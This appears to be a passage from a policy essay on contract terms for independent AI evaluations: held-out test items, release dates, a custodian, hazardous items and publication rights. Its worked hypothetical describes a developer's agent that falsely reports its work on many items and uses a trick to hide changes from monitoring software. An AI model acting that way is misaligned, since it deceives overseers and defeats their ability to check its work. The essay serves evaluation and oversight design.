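The 90% trigger in clause 8 counts only the held-out items, because a model that had memorised all 300 visible items would need to pass only 60 of the other 100 to reach 90% overall. The trigger also excludes unreleased models, because publishing the items would reveal that one of them had passed. A lucky score could still trigger an early release of the items, since a model with a true pass rate of 85% has about a one in ten chance of passing at least 90 of 100. That wouldn't do much harm, because the test would already be near the end of its useful life.

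Releasing the harness on delivery lets outsiders check how the contractor ran the test. OpenAI supports a weaker version of this in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, where it wants evaluators to disclose the harness, the resources available to the model and the checks they made on the results. Code that connects the harness to the developer's internal systems would stay private.

If the parties sign on 1 March 2027 and the contractor delivers six months later, the dates could run as follows:

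| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The contractor publishes the funding and the terms |
| 1 September 2027 | It delivers the test, releases the harness and gives the custodian a copy |
| 10 January 2028 | It sends the developer a draft report on a new model |
| 9 February 2028 | It publishes the report |
| 9 April 2028 | Last date for any passage that the developer delayed |
| 1 September 2029 | It releases the items |

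The 24 months run from delivery because neither side can dispute that date later. The developer also makes its last payment on delivery, so it can't withhold money over a result it dislikes.

### An unfavourable finding

In the January draft, the developer's new agent passes 243 of the 300 visible items, or 81%, but only 62 of the 100 held-out items. It gave a false account of its work on 38% of the held-out items. The 19-point gap between the two scores is about twice what chance would plausibly produce, so the developer probably trained on the visible items or chose this version partly because it did well on them.

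The developer asks the contractor to remove three things. The first is the 62% score, which the developer considers misleading. None of the permitted grounds for removal applies, so the score stays, but the developer can correct factual errors and have its reply printed in the report.

The developer also objects to a paragraph that reveals how it rewards the agent in training, which is plausibly a trade secret. The contractor rewrites the paragraph to say that training sometimes rewarded false reports, without giving the reward formula. If the developer still objected and the referee hadn't decided by 9 February, the contractor would publish the report without the paragraph and mark the gap.

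The last request concerns a trick that the agent used to hide changes from the developer's monitoring software. The developer needs time to fix the fault, so it can delay the passage about the trick until 9 April. The rest of the report comes out on 9 February. If the delay applied to the whole report, one security fault could hold up every other finding for two months.

Under OpenAI's excerpted terms, by contrast, the developer could withhold all of this without giving a reason.

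### A hazardous item

In the spring of 2028, a reviewer notices that item 212 relies on a weakness in a real program that thousands of companies use. Item 305 contains code that someone could easily turn into a working computer virus. Both are due for release in September 2029.

The referee, with help from a security specialist, decides that item 212 can be released 90 days after the program's maker fixes the weakness. Item 305 will never be safe to publish, so the custodian keeps it. The contractor tells the public how many items it has withheld, what they are about and how models scored on them. If the maker fixes its program in time, outsiders will be able to examine 399 of the 400 items.

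The contractor and the developer shouldn't make this decision by themselves. A developer might call an item hazardous because its model fails it, and a contractor might do the same to hide a badly written question.

For a test made up mostly of dangerous material, the contractor could replace the release date with a duty to show the items to vetted researchers.

### A sale to the developer

On 1 November 2028, 14 months after delivery, the developer buys the contractor. If the two companies had been the only parties to the agreement, the release clause would now be nearly useless, because two parties can normally cancel a contract by mutual consent and the developer would control both.

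The custodian is there to prevent this. Because it signed the agreement, the other two can't cancel its rights without its consent. At signing, the contractor also gave the custodian a written licence to publish the items on the release date. Under section 205 of the US Copyright Act, a signed non-exclusive licence generally prevails over a later transfer of the copyright, so the licence would survive even if the developer bought only the test and not the whole company. Software escrow firms already play a similar role, holding source code for customers in case a supplier fails.

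The custodian can't keep the 100 held-out items secret from the developer, because the developer now employs the people who wrote them. But the custodian can send its copy to another evaluator, which would keep testing rival models with the items and mark any later score for the developer's models as unreliable. The custodian's licence has to allow this.

The parties could instead agree that any sale to a developer triggers the immediate release of all 400 items. That would be simpler and would deter a buyer that wanted to suppress the test. But it would make a working test unusable ten months early and could lower the price the contractor gets for its business. The custodian seems better unless nobody suitable will take the job.

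The harness would stay available under its open licence, but other evaluators might have to maintain it themselves.

### Objections, and what to concede

A developer's best objection is that it pays $1.2 million and its rivals benefit, because they could license the test as soon as it is ready or wait two years and get it free. A reasonable concession is to give the developer sole use of the visible items for the first year, as long as the contractor can still test rival models and publish their scores.

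The parties could also share the cost. Suppose the contractor sells licences to other developers for $200,000 each and passes half of each fee to the original sponsor. After six sales, the sponsor would have recovered $600,000. But a developer with a share of the contractor's income might have the kind of financial interest that Illinois prohibits between a developer and its auditor, so charging the sponsor less at the start would be safer.

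The 90% trigger could also draw objections, because a rival's model could pass 90% after three months and end the sponsor's private use. The contractor could agree not to apply the trigger during the first year. The public would lose little, because the harness and the scores would already be available.

Developers are right that secrets can leak in unexpected ways. Some models can output log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Charnock, Tlaie and their co-authors warn that an evaluator can use them to work out details of a model's size and design, so a results file that looks harmless could reveal a trade secret. The contractor can agree to publish the model's written answers and scores without the log-probabilities.

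A harder objection is that a developer might commission fewer tests if the critical reports it pays for could be evidence against it. To ease that concern, the contractor can offer concessions such as identifying an unreleased model only by a code name. But it shouldn't let the developer veto publication, because readers would then see mostly favourable results.

Some developers will insist on owning the test. The contractor can accept this if it gets a permanent licence to run the test on any model, charge for doing so, publish the results and release the items on schedule. Those rights would give it nearly everything it needs. The licence in OpenAI's excerpts grants fewer rights. If the developer also refuses to release all the items, the contractor could settle for releasing 100 chosen at random, which would be enough for outsiders to estimate how many of the test's items are faulty.

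A contractor should protect the right to publish findings above any other right. Outsiders who never see a test can write another one, but they can't reconstruct its results on a model that only the developer can run.

A small non-profit may not be able to get even these fallback terms alone. Charnock and colleagues recommend contract templates to save drafting time, and a template that several evaluators used would also make it harder for a developer to play them off against one another. California could also help. Its agency must consider whether an IVO can reach conclusions free from the developer's control, with "contractual safeguards" where appropriate. The agency could reasonably decide that an evaluator whose client can veto its reports doesn't qualify. Developers could still hire evaluators without the designation, but they would have to explain why.
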